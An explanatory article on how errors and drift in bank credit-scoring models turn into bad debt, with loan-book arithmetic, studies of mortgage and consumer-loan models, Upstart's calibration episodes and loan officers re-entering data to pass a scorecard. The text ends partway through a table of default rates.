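# Bad debt from unmonitored predictive models in banking: how the losses arise and what human oversight can catch

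## How an error in a credit model becomes bad debt

A credit model is a statistical procedure that uses facts about an applicant to estimate the chance that they will not repay a loan. Banks and other lenders use the estimate to decide who gets credit, how much and at what price. When the estimate is too low, the lender approves loans that it would otherwise have refused or priced higher. Some of these loans become bad debt, which the lender no longer expects to collect and writes off, meaning that it removes the balance from its books as a loss.

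Every credit model is wrong about some borrowers, and lenders charge enough interest to cover a certain number of defaults. Errors become expensive when they run in the same direction across thousands of loans and nobody compares the model's estimates with actual repayments.

### From application to write-off

When a person applies online for a $5,000 loan, the lender gathers their stated income, job and rent, and a credit bureau's record of their earlier debts. Some of these items will be missing, so the lender needs a rule for handling the gaps. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, list several, including filling the blank with the average value. They warn that missing income data can significantly affect the assessment of a borrower's risk.

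The model combines the data into a score, a number on a scale from riskier to safer. The lender then converts the score into a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower stops paying within a set period, often 12 or 24 months. The lender estimates the PD from past borrowers. If 40 of every 1,000 with the same score defaulted within the period, the PD is 4%. When the lender applies that figure to a new applicant, it assumes that the applicant is like those earlier borrowers.

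The lender also sets a cut-off, the score or PD that separates the applications it approves from those it refuses or sends to manual review. Our applicant is on the approval side and gets the loan. If a member of staff had refused the loan anyway, that would have been an override, a person's decision against the model's recommendation.

For some months after paying out a loan, the lender cannot tell whether approving it was a mistake. The first sign is that the borrower misses payments. Lenders commonly declare a default once a payment is 90 days late. Collections staff try to recover the balance, and the share they fail to recover is the loss given default (LGD). If they recover $1,000 of a $5,000 balance, the LGD is 80% and the lender writes off $4,000.

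Well before it writes off a loan, the lender records a provision, a sum set aside against expected losses. The provision reduces profit when the lender records it, and the later write-off uses it up. If the PD used for approvals is too low and the lender also calculates provisions from it, the lender will also set aside too little, and its accounts will look healthy until the bad loans surface.

### The arithmetic of one loan book

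The standard formula for the loss that a lender should expect on a loan is:

expected loss = PD × LGD × balance

For the applicant above, that is 0.04 × 0.80 × $5,000, or $160.

An illustrative lender grants 10,000 such loans a year, a total of $50 million. The predicted PD averages 4% and the LGD is 80%, so the lender expects to lose $1.6 million to defaults. It earns a margin of 5% of balances, or $2.5 million, after funding and running costs but before credit losses. It therefore expects to keep $0.9 million.

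Suppose the model understates defaults by 37% (the source for this figure is under "When borrowers and the economy change"). The predicted rate of 4% is then 63% of the true rate, so the true rate is 4% ÷ 0.63, or about 6.35%.

| | Prediction correct | Defaults understated by 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 4% | 6.35% |
| Number of defaults | 400 | 635 |
| Loss from defaults | $1.6m | $2.54m |
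| Margin before that loss | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Result | $0.9m profit | $0.04m loss |

An extra 235 defaults among 10,000 loans are enough to eliminate this lender's profit. Each loan brings in a margin of $250 and each default costs $4,000, so one default cancels the margin on 16 loans. The lender therefore breaks even when one borrower in 16 defaults, a rate of 6.25%.

A lender that trusts its model would sensibly approve anyone with a PD below the break-even rate of 6.25%. If the model understates every applicant's risk by 37%, a person with a stated PD of 6.25% really has a PD of about 9.9%, and the expected loss on that loan is nearly $400 against a margin of $250. Loans with a stated PD above roughly 3.9% lose money on average. The lender could fix this by lowering the cut-off to 3.9%, because the model still ranks riskier borrowers behind safer ones. Only its calibration, the match between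 predicted and actual default rates, has failed. If the model no longer ranked borrowers correctly, lowering the cut-off would help much less.

Errors in the other two terms of the formula matter less in this loan book. Even if the lender recovered nothing from defaulters (an LGD of 100%), a 4% default rate would produce credit losses of $2 million and leave a profit of $0.5 million. Making every loan larger would raise margin and losses together. Loan size becomes dangerous when the largest loans go to people whose risk the model understates, which is one reason to start unfamiliar customers on small amounts. Toronto Centre's *Supervision of Bank Model Risk Management* (2021), a training note for bank supervisors, recommends limiting new card customers' credit lines where a model's accuracy is weak.

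The example is useful for judging proportions but does not describe an actual bank. It assumes that all loans are the same size, that the whole balance is outstanding at default, and that the margin and the losses fall within a single year. Real borrowers usually repay something before they default, which makes the true loss smaller. But the example also credits the lender with a full margin on loans that default; without it, the result in the right-hand column would be worse by about $160,000. The example also applies the same 37% error to every applicant, while real errors usually vary.

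### Why automation matters

Loan officers misjudge applicants too, but they do not all make the same mistake. Suppose 50 officers each misjudge the default rate of their own customers by about 2 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical error across the whole loan book is 2 ÷ √50, or about 0.3 points. In practice, officers share training and prejudices, so less of the error would cancel. With a single model, none of the error cancels, because the bank applies the same wrong rule to every applicant.

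In the illustrative book, each month in which the error goes unnoticed adds about 830 loans, $4.2 million in balances and some $78,000 in unplanned losses. The model usually will not correct itself. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops on AI with 13 of them in 2025. *AI’s impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 lets a model go on learning after deployment. The banks have a good reason, since a fixed model is stable and easier to audit, but an error then stays in place until a person changes something.

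Consistency also has advantages, because one correction to a model fixes every later decision, which no lender can achieve with 50 loan officers. The banks in the workshops credited AI scoring with more accurate risk assessment and lower default rates, though Singh and colleagues add that banks found it hard to put a financial figure on these benefits.

It is hard to tell how many credit decisions are now automatic, because the available surveys mostly count firms that use AI, and a firm can use AI without using it to approve loans. The European Banking Authority found that 92% of EU banks use AI of some kind. Its *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate figure for it.

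The most direct evidence from a supervisor comes from the same workshops. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises the banks' own accounts, in which AI scoring supports decisions that people make, except on small retail loans. Banks automate those "often" according to one slide and "sometimes" according to another. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring, but the ECB had picked the 13 from banks that reported such uses. It also describes the ten as about 67% of the large banks with AI credit scoring in live use, which implies a total of about 15. Some 110 large banks filed the ECB's annual return for 2024, so perhaps one in seven had AI scoring in production.

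That proportion almost certainly understates automation. Singh and colleagues point out that it remains unclear whether EU law counts logistic regression as AI. Logistic regression is a much older statistical technique that is common in credit scoring. A bank could approve all of its small loans automatically with a traditional scorecard and not appear in the count.

Broader surveys give higher figures. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of financial firms had at least a pilot of AI in credit risk modelling, though the sample included more financial technology companies than traditional institutions. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, in which 299 of 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. SAS and Microsoft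 both sell AI products to banks, and "use in decisions" can mean only that a loan officer sees a score on a screen. Full automation is probably common for small consumer loans and much rarer for large or complicated ones.

### Model risk

Supervisors call the danger in these examples model risk, and the three main US banking regulators issued new guidance on it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". Such consequences may come from decisions that rely on a model's output. In the illustrative book, the wrong PD leads to losses only once the lender approves loans because of it.

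The regulators consider a model's inherent risk, exposure and purpose. Inherent risk depends on the model's assumptions, its complexity and the quality and limits of its data. Exposure is how much the model's output influences business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio, here $50 million a year. The same 37% error would therefore be minor in a trial of 50 loans but serious in the lender's main product. On purpose, models used to manage a bank's financial risks rank above other models.

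The regulators also warn that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused". Suppose the illustrative lender built its model on long-standing account holders, and its predictions for them are excellent. The sales department then starts using the model for new customers from a price-comparison website. Even with no error in the code, the PDs may be far too low because they are based on a different kind of borrower. Toronto Centre describes new products and new customers as a common problem for banks, and advises separate models that use outside data, such as the loss records of similar banks.

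A test of the model alone would miss this fault, because someone has to know what the lender is using the model for. The regulators therefore ask banks to consider further analysis before they extend a model beyond its original application. They also ask banks to look at models together, since several may share the same data or assumptions, as they do when a lender bases both its approvals and its provisions on one PD.

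### What "unmonitored" means, and who is meant to notice

Monitoring means regularly comparing a live model's inputs, outputs and results with what the lender expected, and reporting the comparison to someone who must act on it. A model is unmonitored if any part of this is missing, and the losses are the same whichever part it is. The lender may produce no report of results, so nobody compares the predicted 4% default rate with the actual one. It may produce a monthly report that nobody is required to read. Or an analyst may read the report and see the problem but lack the authority to move the cut-off or stop the model, while the managers who have that authority are judged on how much they lend.

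Evidence on how often this happens is thin, and little of it concerns credit models specifically. In a survey reported by IT-Online, only 19% of banks had real-time monitoring for drift, meaning a change after launch in the applicants, or in the link between their data and default, that makes a model less accurate. A monthly report may be enough for a lender that waits a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted. It is more worrying that 42% of banks had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits. In Britain, a 2026 survey of firms about AI by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that controls on data risk were more common before deployment than ongoing monitoring and review, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

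National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA also found some firms had put AI tools to work before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions. By contrast, most banks in the ECB's workshops said they regularly monitored their models' performance. Large banks probably seldom go without monitoring entirely, though partial gaps are probably not unusual.

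Lenders often answer such concerns by pointing to a "human in the loop", which can mean either human review or human oversight. Human review means that a person examines an individual application before the decision is final. Human oversight is broader and makes people responsible for the model as a whole, with the information and authority to correct or stop it. Review is one form of oversight, but a lender can have someone review every loan and still have nobody who knows the default rate. The ECB found that banks interpret "human in the loop" differently, and that at some banks the human only explained credit decisions to customers who asked.

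A reviewer might spot a forged payslip that the model would miss. But a reviewer who handled 100 of the loans in the illustrative book, and later learned how they turned out, could not tell that the model was faulty. About 4 of those loans would default with a correct model and about 6 with the faulty one, and chance alone commonly moves such a number by 2 in either direction. Across all 10,000 loans, there would be 400 defaults with a correct model and 635 with the faulty one, while chance would account for a difference of only about 20. (This assumes that borrowers default independently, which stops being true in a recession.) Someone therefore has to add up the defaults across the whole book to see the error.

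Some regulators have moved towards the same view. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Several firms at the Bank of England's roundtables also wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). These firms were discussing AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, and some wanted fewer constraints on adoption, so they have an interest in this view. The arithmetic of credit models still supports it, because a person can find a 37% error in the default rate only by looking at many loans at once.

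## When borrowers and the economy change

A credit model can understate defaults by 37% without any fault in its code, because new borrowers or economic conditions may differ from past ones. This drift can come from a change in who applies or in how risky similar applicants are. A lender can notice a change in who applies much sooner.

### New kinds of applicant and new levels of risk

Let x stand for everything a lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and credit history. P(x) describes how common each kind of applicant is. P(default given x) is the true chance that an applicant with those facts will default, and the PD is an estimate of it.

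Suppose the illustrative lender has two equal-sized groups of customers, with PDs of 2% and 6%, so the average is 4%. An advertising campaign then attracts more of the riskier group, until they make up 80% of customers. The default rate rises to 5.2% (0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6%). P(x) has changed, but the PDs are still correct for both groups. The average prediction also rises to 5.2% as soon as the applications arrive, so the lender can react before anyone misses a payment.

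Now suppose the two groups stay equal in size, but a recession raises their default rates to 3.2% and 9.4%. The true average is about 6.3%, while the average prediction is still 4%. P(default given x) has changed, but nothing in the applications reveals it, so the lender finds out only when borrowers stop paying.

In practice the two changes overlap. Customers from a price-comparison website may differ from earlier customers in ways that the lender does not record, perhaps because other lenders have already refused many of them. They then default more often than earlier customers who gave the same answers on their forms, so a change in who applies looks like a change in P(default given x) in the lender's data.

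### Ranking power without calibration

A recession usually adds more percentage points to some borrowers' risk of default than to others', so it is more realistic to assume that it adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of default, PD ÷ (1 − PD). Logistic regression calculates an applicant's log-odds by starting from a constant and adding or subtracting an amount for each fact about the applicant. A general downturn acts roughly like an increase in the constant.

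An increase of 0.49 (0.487 before rounding) multiplies every borrower's odds of default by about 1.63. A PD of 4% means odds of 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or 0.0417. Multiplying those odds by 1.63 gives 0.0678, which is a PD of 6.35%, the true rate in the faulty loan book.

| Predicted PD | True PD after the shift | Extra defaults per 10,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 62 |
| 4% | 6.35% | 235 |
| 10% | 15.3% | 531 |
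| 20% | 28.9% | 892 |

Every PD in the table is now wrong, but the order of the borrowers has not changed. The usual measure of ranking, the AUC (area under the curve), depends only on that order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher PD than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A lender that looked only at the AUC would see no problem while it lost money. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore tracks ranking and calibration separately for each year that a model is in use.

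If only the constant has moved, the lender can add 0.49 to each borrower's log-odds and keep the rest of the model. If the recession hits some kinds of borrower much harder than others, the ranking of borrowers by risk changes too, and the lender needs a new model.

### Mortgages from 2004 to 2016

The 37% error comes from *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation working paper that tested default models on nearly 24 million American mortgages granted between 2004 and 2016. Kiefer and Mayock counted a mortgage as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender began foreclosure or wrote off the loan.

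They trained each model on the loans of a single year, using facts available when the lender granted the loan. These included the borrower's credit score, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the loan as a share of the home's value. They then applied the model to the loans of all 13 years and compared the predicted number of defaults with the actual number:

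error = (predicted defaults − actual defaults) ÷ actual defaults

The logistic regression trained on 2006 loans understated defaults among 2007 loans by 37% for home purchases and by more than 52% for refinancing.

The default rates in the study show which kind of drift caused the error. Among purchase loans, 8.6% of those from 2006 defaulted, and 11.8% of those from 2007. An error of −37% means the model predicted about 7.4% for 2007. A logistic regression reproduces the default rate of its training data exactly, so the fall from 8.6% to 7.4% must come from a change in the recorded facts about borrowers and loans. Those facts made the 2007 loans look slightly safer, probably because the share with a fixed interest rate had risen from 78% to 90%. The entire error therefore came from a change in P(default given x), and a lender that checked only its incoming applications would have concluded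 that risk had fallen slightly.

Models trained on bad years made the opposite error. The one trained on 2007 purchase loans overstated defaults by 47% in 2006 and by 363% in 2015. A lender using it in 2015 would have turned away many people who would have repaid.

The errors were much smaller when the economy was steadier. Predictions from the model trained on 2012 purchase loans ranged from 5% too high to 20% too low for loans from 2013 to 2016. In the illustrative loan book, a 20% understatement means a true default rate of 5% and a profit of $0.5 million instead of $0.9 million, while a 52% understatement means a default rate of 8.3% and a loss of about $0.8 million. The 37% error is therefore realistic for the start of a severe housing crisis but too high for an ordinary year.

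The study makes the models look more accurate than they would have been in practice, because nobody could have used the 2006 model in 2007. The 24-month results for 2006 loans were not complete until the end of 2008. A lender in 2007 would have had to rely on older loans, and the errors were generally larger the more economic conditions differed between the training and test years.

### Why perfect forecasts did not solve the problem

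Lenders often add economic forecasts to their models. To test how much this could help, Kiefer and Mayock gave the models the actual changes in local house prices, mortgage rates and local unemployment over the 24 months after each loan. Even with this "perfect foresight", the model trained on 2006 data understated 2007 defaults by 12% for purchase loans and 32% for refinancing. Perfect forecasts removed about two-thirds of the error for purchase loans but less than two-fifths for refinancing, and real forecasts would have removed less.

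Their explanation starts from one common theory, in which borrowers default when they run short of money and also owe more than the home is worth, so that selling it would not clear the debt. The lender cannot observe either event in advance, so it uses the loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios as stand-ins. How well these ratios predict the events depends on the economy.

A $180,000 mortgage on a $200,000 home has an LTV of 90% on the application form, whether the buyer took it out in 2006 or 2007. For 2006 buyers, house prices fell by about 5% on average over the next two years, which would leave this home worth about $190,000. An owner who lost their job could still sell it and repay the loan (ignoring the costs of selling). For 2007 buyers, prices fell by 12% over the next two years, which would leave the home worth $176,000, less than the debt. Local unemployment rates also roughly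 doubled for the 2007 buyers, so more of them needed to sell.

In symbols, let E be the triggering event and suppose that it raises the chance of default by a fixed amount b:

chance of default = a + b × E

The lender does not know E, so it estimates it from x, using loans from year s:

E ≈ c<sub>s</sub> + d<sub>s</sub> × x

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

chance of default ≈ (a + b × c<sub>s</sub>) + (b × d<sub>s</sub>) × x

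The constant and the weight on x both depend on the year of the training data, even if a and b never change. A model trained on data from a year of rising house prices gives the LTV a small weight because few homes lost value that year, whatever the size of the loan.

Kiefer and Mayock checked this with a long-running survey of American households. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher raised a borrower's chance of owing more than the home was worth two years later by about 1 percentage point. For households surveyed in 2009, it raised that chance by more than 5 percentage points.

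The weights in the default models changed as well. Among 2007 purchase loans, people who borrowed more than 99% of the home's value were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60%. Among 2016 loans, the gap was 0.9 points. Part of this fall came from fewer defaults overall, since the default rate fell to less than a sixth of its 2007 level. But the loan-to-value (LTV) gap shrank about twentyfold, while the gap between the best and worst credit scores shrank only about sevenfold, from 36 points to 4.8, roughly in line with the default rate. The credit score therefore kept most of its predictive value, but LTV lost much of its importance once house prices were rising, and changing only the models' constant would not have corrected for that.

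Borrowers' expectations may add to the problem. People who expect house prices to rise may borrow a different amount from people who don't, so the same loan-to-value ratio can indicate different risks of default in different years. Rajan, Seru and Vig had blamed an earlier failure of default models on lenders who gathered less information about borrowers when they planned to sell the loans. That explanation cannot account for all the errors, because Kiefer and Mayock still found large ones after 2008, when the market for selling the riskiest loans had almost disappeared.

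### Machine learning and mixed training data

Kiefer and Mayock also tried random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees' predictions of whether a loan will default. A random forest can pick up complicated patterns that a simple logistic regression misses. With perfect foresight, the forest usually did worse than the logistic model, which suggests that simplicity was not why the logistic model failed.

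The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the random forests. For the logistic model, the researchers added up the PDs of all the loans, but for the forests they counted the loans that at least 70% of the trees had classed as defaults. They chose that threshold using 2004 data, and the total depends heavily on it. A lender could instead convert the trees' votes into calibrated PDs. The results are good evidence that a more flexible method does not solve the problem of drift by itself, but weaker evidence that random forests are worse than logistic regression at estimating credit risk.

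A lender can train its models on both good and bad years from the past, though not on future years. To test the effect of this mix, the researchers trained models on all years except the one they were predicting. The table gives the errors for 2007 purchase loans.

| Method | Worst understatement with one year of training data | All years except 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −85% | −55% |
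| Logistic regression, perfect foresight | −90% | −4% |
| Random forest, perfect foresight | −96% | +216% |

Mixed data protected the logistic models from the worst errors. But without foresight, the mixed model understated 2007 defaults by 55%, more than the 37% from 2006 data alone. Most years in the mix were calmer than 2007, so the average was too optimistic for a crisis. The much smaller error of −4% required perfect knowledge of the next two years. All the mixed models for 2007 also used loans from later years, which no lender could have had at the time.

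Mixing training years did not always help the logistic models, even with foresight. For refinancing loans from 2014 and 2015, when defaults were very rare, the mixed model overstated defaults by 303% and 563%, more than any model trained on a single year. For the forests, mixing prevented the most extreme understatements but often produced very large overstatements. The researchers did not establish why.

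Training on a mix of good and bad years is still a sensible default for a lender using logistic regression, because it limits the damage from a wrong guess about the economy, but it does not help the lender recognize when a crisis is starting.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Kiefer and Mayock measured only the level of defaults, not how well models rank borrowers by risk, and the newest loans in their data are now ten years old. More recent tests have measured both, and the results mostly show that ranking stays accurate longer than calibration.

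The most informative study is *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, by Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026). They trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models on about 135,000 loans from 2013 by LendingClub, an American online lender, and tested them on 293,000 loans from 2016. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

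The models ranked loans from 2016 (AUC 0.62 to 0.66) no worse than other loans from 2013 (AUC 0.61 to 0.65). Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs less than 0.02 higher. Calibration was poor, however, because the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. On average, predicted and actual default rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points.

The researchers then changed only the constant, so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. The gap fell to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The rise in the default rate is about 0.50 in log-odds, which happens to be almost the same as the shift in the table above.

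A lender could not have made this correction in 2016, because it requires knowing how the 2016 loans turned out. The rise in defaults may also be partly an artefact of the dataset, which leaves out loans that were still running when the data ended. A loan can default early but usually takes its full term to be repaid, so leaving out unfinished loans can make a recent year look worse than it was. Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise this explained. When they planted changes in the data, their methods clearly detected only the largest, so the methods may have missed smaller changes in the link between data and default.

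*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports a similar pattern for XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 across the test years, but the cut-off that best balanced missed defaults against false alarms changed from year to year, even though the training data grew to include more recent loans each time.

Models sometimes become worse at ranking borrowers by risk. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compares XGBoost and logistic regression with a newer method that treats a borrower's credit history as a curve over time. All three had a somewhat lower AUC on later loans. The newer method still had a higher AUC than logistic regression, but its advantage of 0.005 over XGBoost was too small to distinguish from chance.

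These results suggest that in fairly calm years a lender can often keep its model and correct the level of its PDs. There is less reason to expect this to be enough in a crisis. American unemployment was falling between 2013 and 2016, whereas the changing importance of the LTV in the mortgage study suggests that a housing crash can disturb the model's ranking as well as the level of its PDs. None of the results suggests that a newer method prevents drift.

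### The pandemic and Upstart's 2021 loans

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an unusual kind of drift, because defaults fell during an economic shock. Upstart is an American company whose model assesses applicants for loans from banks and credit unions. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (2022), Dave Girouard, then its chief executive, attributes the fall in 2020 to government stimulus and says that defaults rose sharply when the stimulus ended in late 2021.

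Stimulus can make a model underestimate future defaults. Suppose it lowers everyone's log-odds of default by 0.49. Borrowers who would normally default at a rate of 6.35% then default at 4%, and a lender that calibrates its model on these repayments will predict 4% for the next applicants. When the support ends, the rate returns to 6.35%, and the lender has the faulty loan book of the earlier example. If the lender leaves out the pandemic years, it loses its most recent evidence. Someone has to decide how much weight to give those years, because the repayment data alone cannot show which behaviour will last.

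In March 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that an analyst at Wedbush Securities had downgraded Upstart's shares because late payments were rising. The analyst found that Upstart's securitizations from 2021, which are bundles of loans that investors buy, were deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020.

Two years later, the rating agency Morningstar DBRS (2024) found that losses on three of Upstart's 2021 securitizations were above its initial forecasts. A 2022 securitization, called 2022-1, did much worse. The agency had first expected losses of 14.65% of the loans but raised its forecast to 33.75%, and actual losses had already reached 21.11% by February 2024. The agency downgraded one class of the 2022-1 bonds but judged that investors in the three 2021 deals still had sufficient protection.

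These were the rating agency's forecasts, not Upstart's PDs, so they do not measure the model's error directly. They show that professional forecasters also badly underestimated the losses. The first forecast for the 2022-1 deal was 57% below the revised one. The gap in the mortgage study was 52%, but that was for the number of defaults, not losses.

In his August 2022 reply, Girouard distinguished between ranking and calibration, though he didn't use those terms. Across almost two million loans, default rates rose steadily from Upstart's safest risk grade to its riskiest. Girouard said the model separated good borrowers from bad ones five times as precisely as FICO, the standard American credit score, and had "never been more accurate". But the economy could raise or lower default rates on all loans, and he thought it unrealistic to expect a model to predict major economic events or policy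 changes.

Girouard also pointed out that results differed depending on who held the loans. Banks and credit unions generally kept loans to safer borrowers. Upstart expected each of their quarterly vintages (all the loans from one quarter) from 2018 to 2021 to meet or exceed its target return. Institutional investors bought the riskier loans, and Upstart expected 12 of their vintages to beat their targets and five to fall short. Someone who had invested equally in every vintage would earn 9.8% a year before costs, against a target of about 8%.

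A general rise in defaults hurts the holders of the riskiest loans most, which fits the difference between banks and investors. The same shift of 0.49 in log-odds adds about 2 percentage points to a PD of 4% but about 9 points to a PD of 20%. Upstart had an obvious interest in defending its model, though, and the returns it reported were its own forecasts for loans that people were still repaying. Its evidence on ranking is fairly convincing because it consists of actual default rates by risk grade. The good four-year average was less useful to investors who had bought mainly in 2021.

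### The opposite error: refusing too many borrowers

Upstart's next problem was that it responded too cautiously to the economy. On its second-quarter call in 2025, Upstart (2025) told investors that Model 22, a new version launched in early May, was the main reason its conversion rate had risen from 19% to 24%. The conversion rate is the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for an offer. It falls when the model refuses more people, or when it quotes higher interest rates and more people decline.

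In the third quarter, the rate dropped from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart publishes an index of how the economy is affecting its borrowers' risk. When the index rose modestly in July and August, the model responded by approving fewer people and charging more. The index then fell back, and the company saw no material worsening in borrowers' ability to repay. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Girouard says the model was "maybe overreacting". In its written results, however, Upstart (2025) described its AI platform as "performing exactly as designed".

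The caution cost the company revenue. Fees brought in $259 million, about 6% (some $16 million) less than it had planned. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports total lending of $2.9 billion, against the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and the shares opened almost 15% lower the next day.

A rough calculation supports the idea that the lower conversion rate caused most of the gap. Upstart made about 428,000 loans in the quarter. At the previous conversion rate, the same number of requests would have produced about 497,000. The missing 69,000 loans, at the average size of $6,670, come to some $460 million, close to the $400 million by which lending fell short. (This assumes that the new applicants were as suitable as the earlier ones, which may not be true, since applications had grown by over 30%.)

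Investors sued Upstart, and Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes an April 2026 case as at least the second securities suit over the company's risk models. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) notes that Upstart cut its 2025 fee revenue forecast from about $990 million to $946 million. According to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had "knowingly" made the model more conservative. If so, the episode resulted partly from a human decision about how strongly the model should respond to the economy. The complaint's wider claim that Upstart misled investors is an allegation.

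Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. The arithmetic mostly supports this for a lender that bears its own losses. In the illustrative book, the average loan has an expected profit of $90, the $250 margin less $160 of expected losses. If an overcautious model refused 14% of these borrowers, roughly the proportion by which Upstart's conversion rate fell, the lender would lose about $126,000 in profit if they were average borrowers, and probably less, because the model would refuse the riskiest and least profitable first. The same lender lost much more, $940,000, when its model understated defaults by 37%.

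Banks and investors fund most of Upstart's loans, and most of its revenue comes from fees. It therefore loses revenue as soon as lending falls, while others bear much of the cost of bad loans. Refusals are also harder to check than approvals, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Upstart called the 2025 tightening an overreaction because its index went back down, which is reasonable but does not prove that the refused applicants were good risks.

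Upstart was monitoring its model in both episodes. It tracked returns by vintage and default rates by risk grade, and it followed the economy through its index. After the 2025 tightening, it changed its calibration method and expected the change to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion that calibration caused. Lending recovered to about $3.2 billion in the following quarter, according to Upstart (2026). In November 2026, Upstart (2026) reported a record 574,000 loans in a quarter but warned that the economy was again weighing on its near-term outlook.

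Investors lost money on the 2021 loans despite close monitoring, because a lender cannot take back a loan after paying it out. It can change the terms for later applicants, but a lender without monitoring would have kept using the old PDs for them too.

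## When staff, lenders and borrowers work around the model

A credit model can also become inaccurate because people respond to it. Its estimates come from past loans, many of them made when people had little to gain from influencing the facts it uses. Once those facts decide who gets a loan, staff and customers have a reason to make them look better, and lenders have less reason to look at anything else.

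Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past statistical relationships can break down when a new policy changes people's behaviour. Uday Rajan, a finance professor who applied the idea to mortgages, says in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that when incentives change, the link between data and outcomes changes "in a fundamental manner". The recorded facts about borrowers may become inaccurate, or they may stay accurate while borrowers become riskier in ways that nobody records. Either way, applications that look as safe as before are more likely to end in default.

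### Loan officers who kept trying

A lender that distrusts its staff's judgment can forbid them to override the model. A large European bank did this for consumer loans. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 applications that the bank's loan officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010.

An officer typed in the customer's details, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system rejected any application with a rating worse than the cut-off. The officer could not overrule a rejection but could change the details and ask for a new rating. Officers made 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

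The loan officers had good reason to try again, because their bonus, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. The fee for a successful loan was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving the customer's rating by one notch, so officers gained most by getting the customer past the cut-off. Managers also ranked the officers against each other at least once a week.

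On 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, one officer made five attempts in 13 minutes for a loan of €4,000:

| Time | Monthly income | Existing debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Refused |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer withdrew it |
| 4:15 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Refused |
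| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan granted |

Someone correcting a typing error would be unlikely to change a customer's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000, then to €19,000, then back to €10,000 within two minutes.

The bank changed its cut-off during the study, which allowed a much better test than a single loan. On 1 January 2009, management tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Customers rated 12 to 14 now needed a better rating to get a loan. If officers were only correcting mistakes, they should have made about as many attempts for these customers as before.

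| Customer's first rating | Average attempts, cut-off at 14 | Average attempts, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

When the cut-off changed, the jump in attempts moved with it. Officers made many more attempts for customers rated 12, who were now one notch short of approval, and fewer for those rated 15, who were now four notches short. After allowing for differences between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues found that officers made roughly 30% more attempts when the first one failed.

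More attempts could still be a sign of careful work. If so, the final rating would be at least as accurate as any other, and customers with the same final rating would default equally often, however many attempts the officer had made. The default rates over the first 12 months show otherwise:

| Final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14, while it was the cut-off | 7.1% | 12.1% |
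| 11, while it was the cut-off | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| 11, before it became the cut-off | 4.7% | 5.8% |

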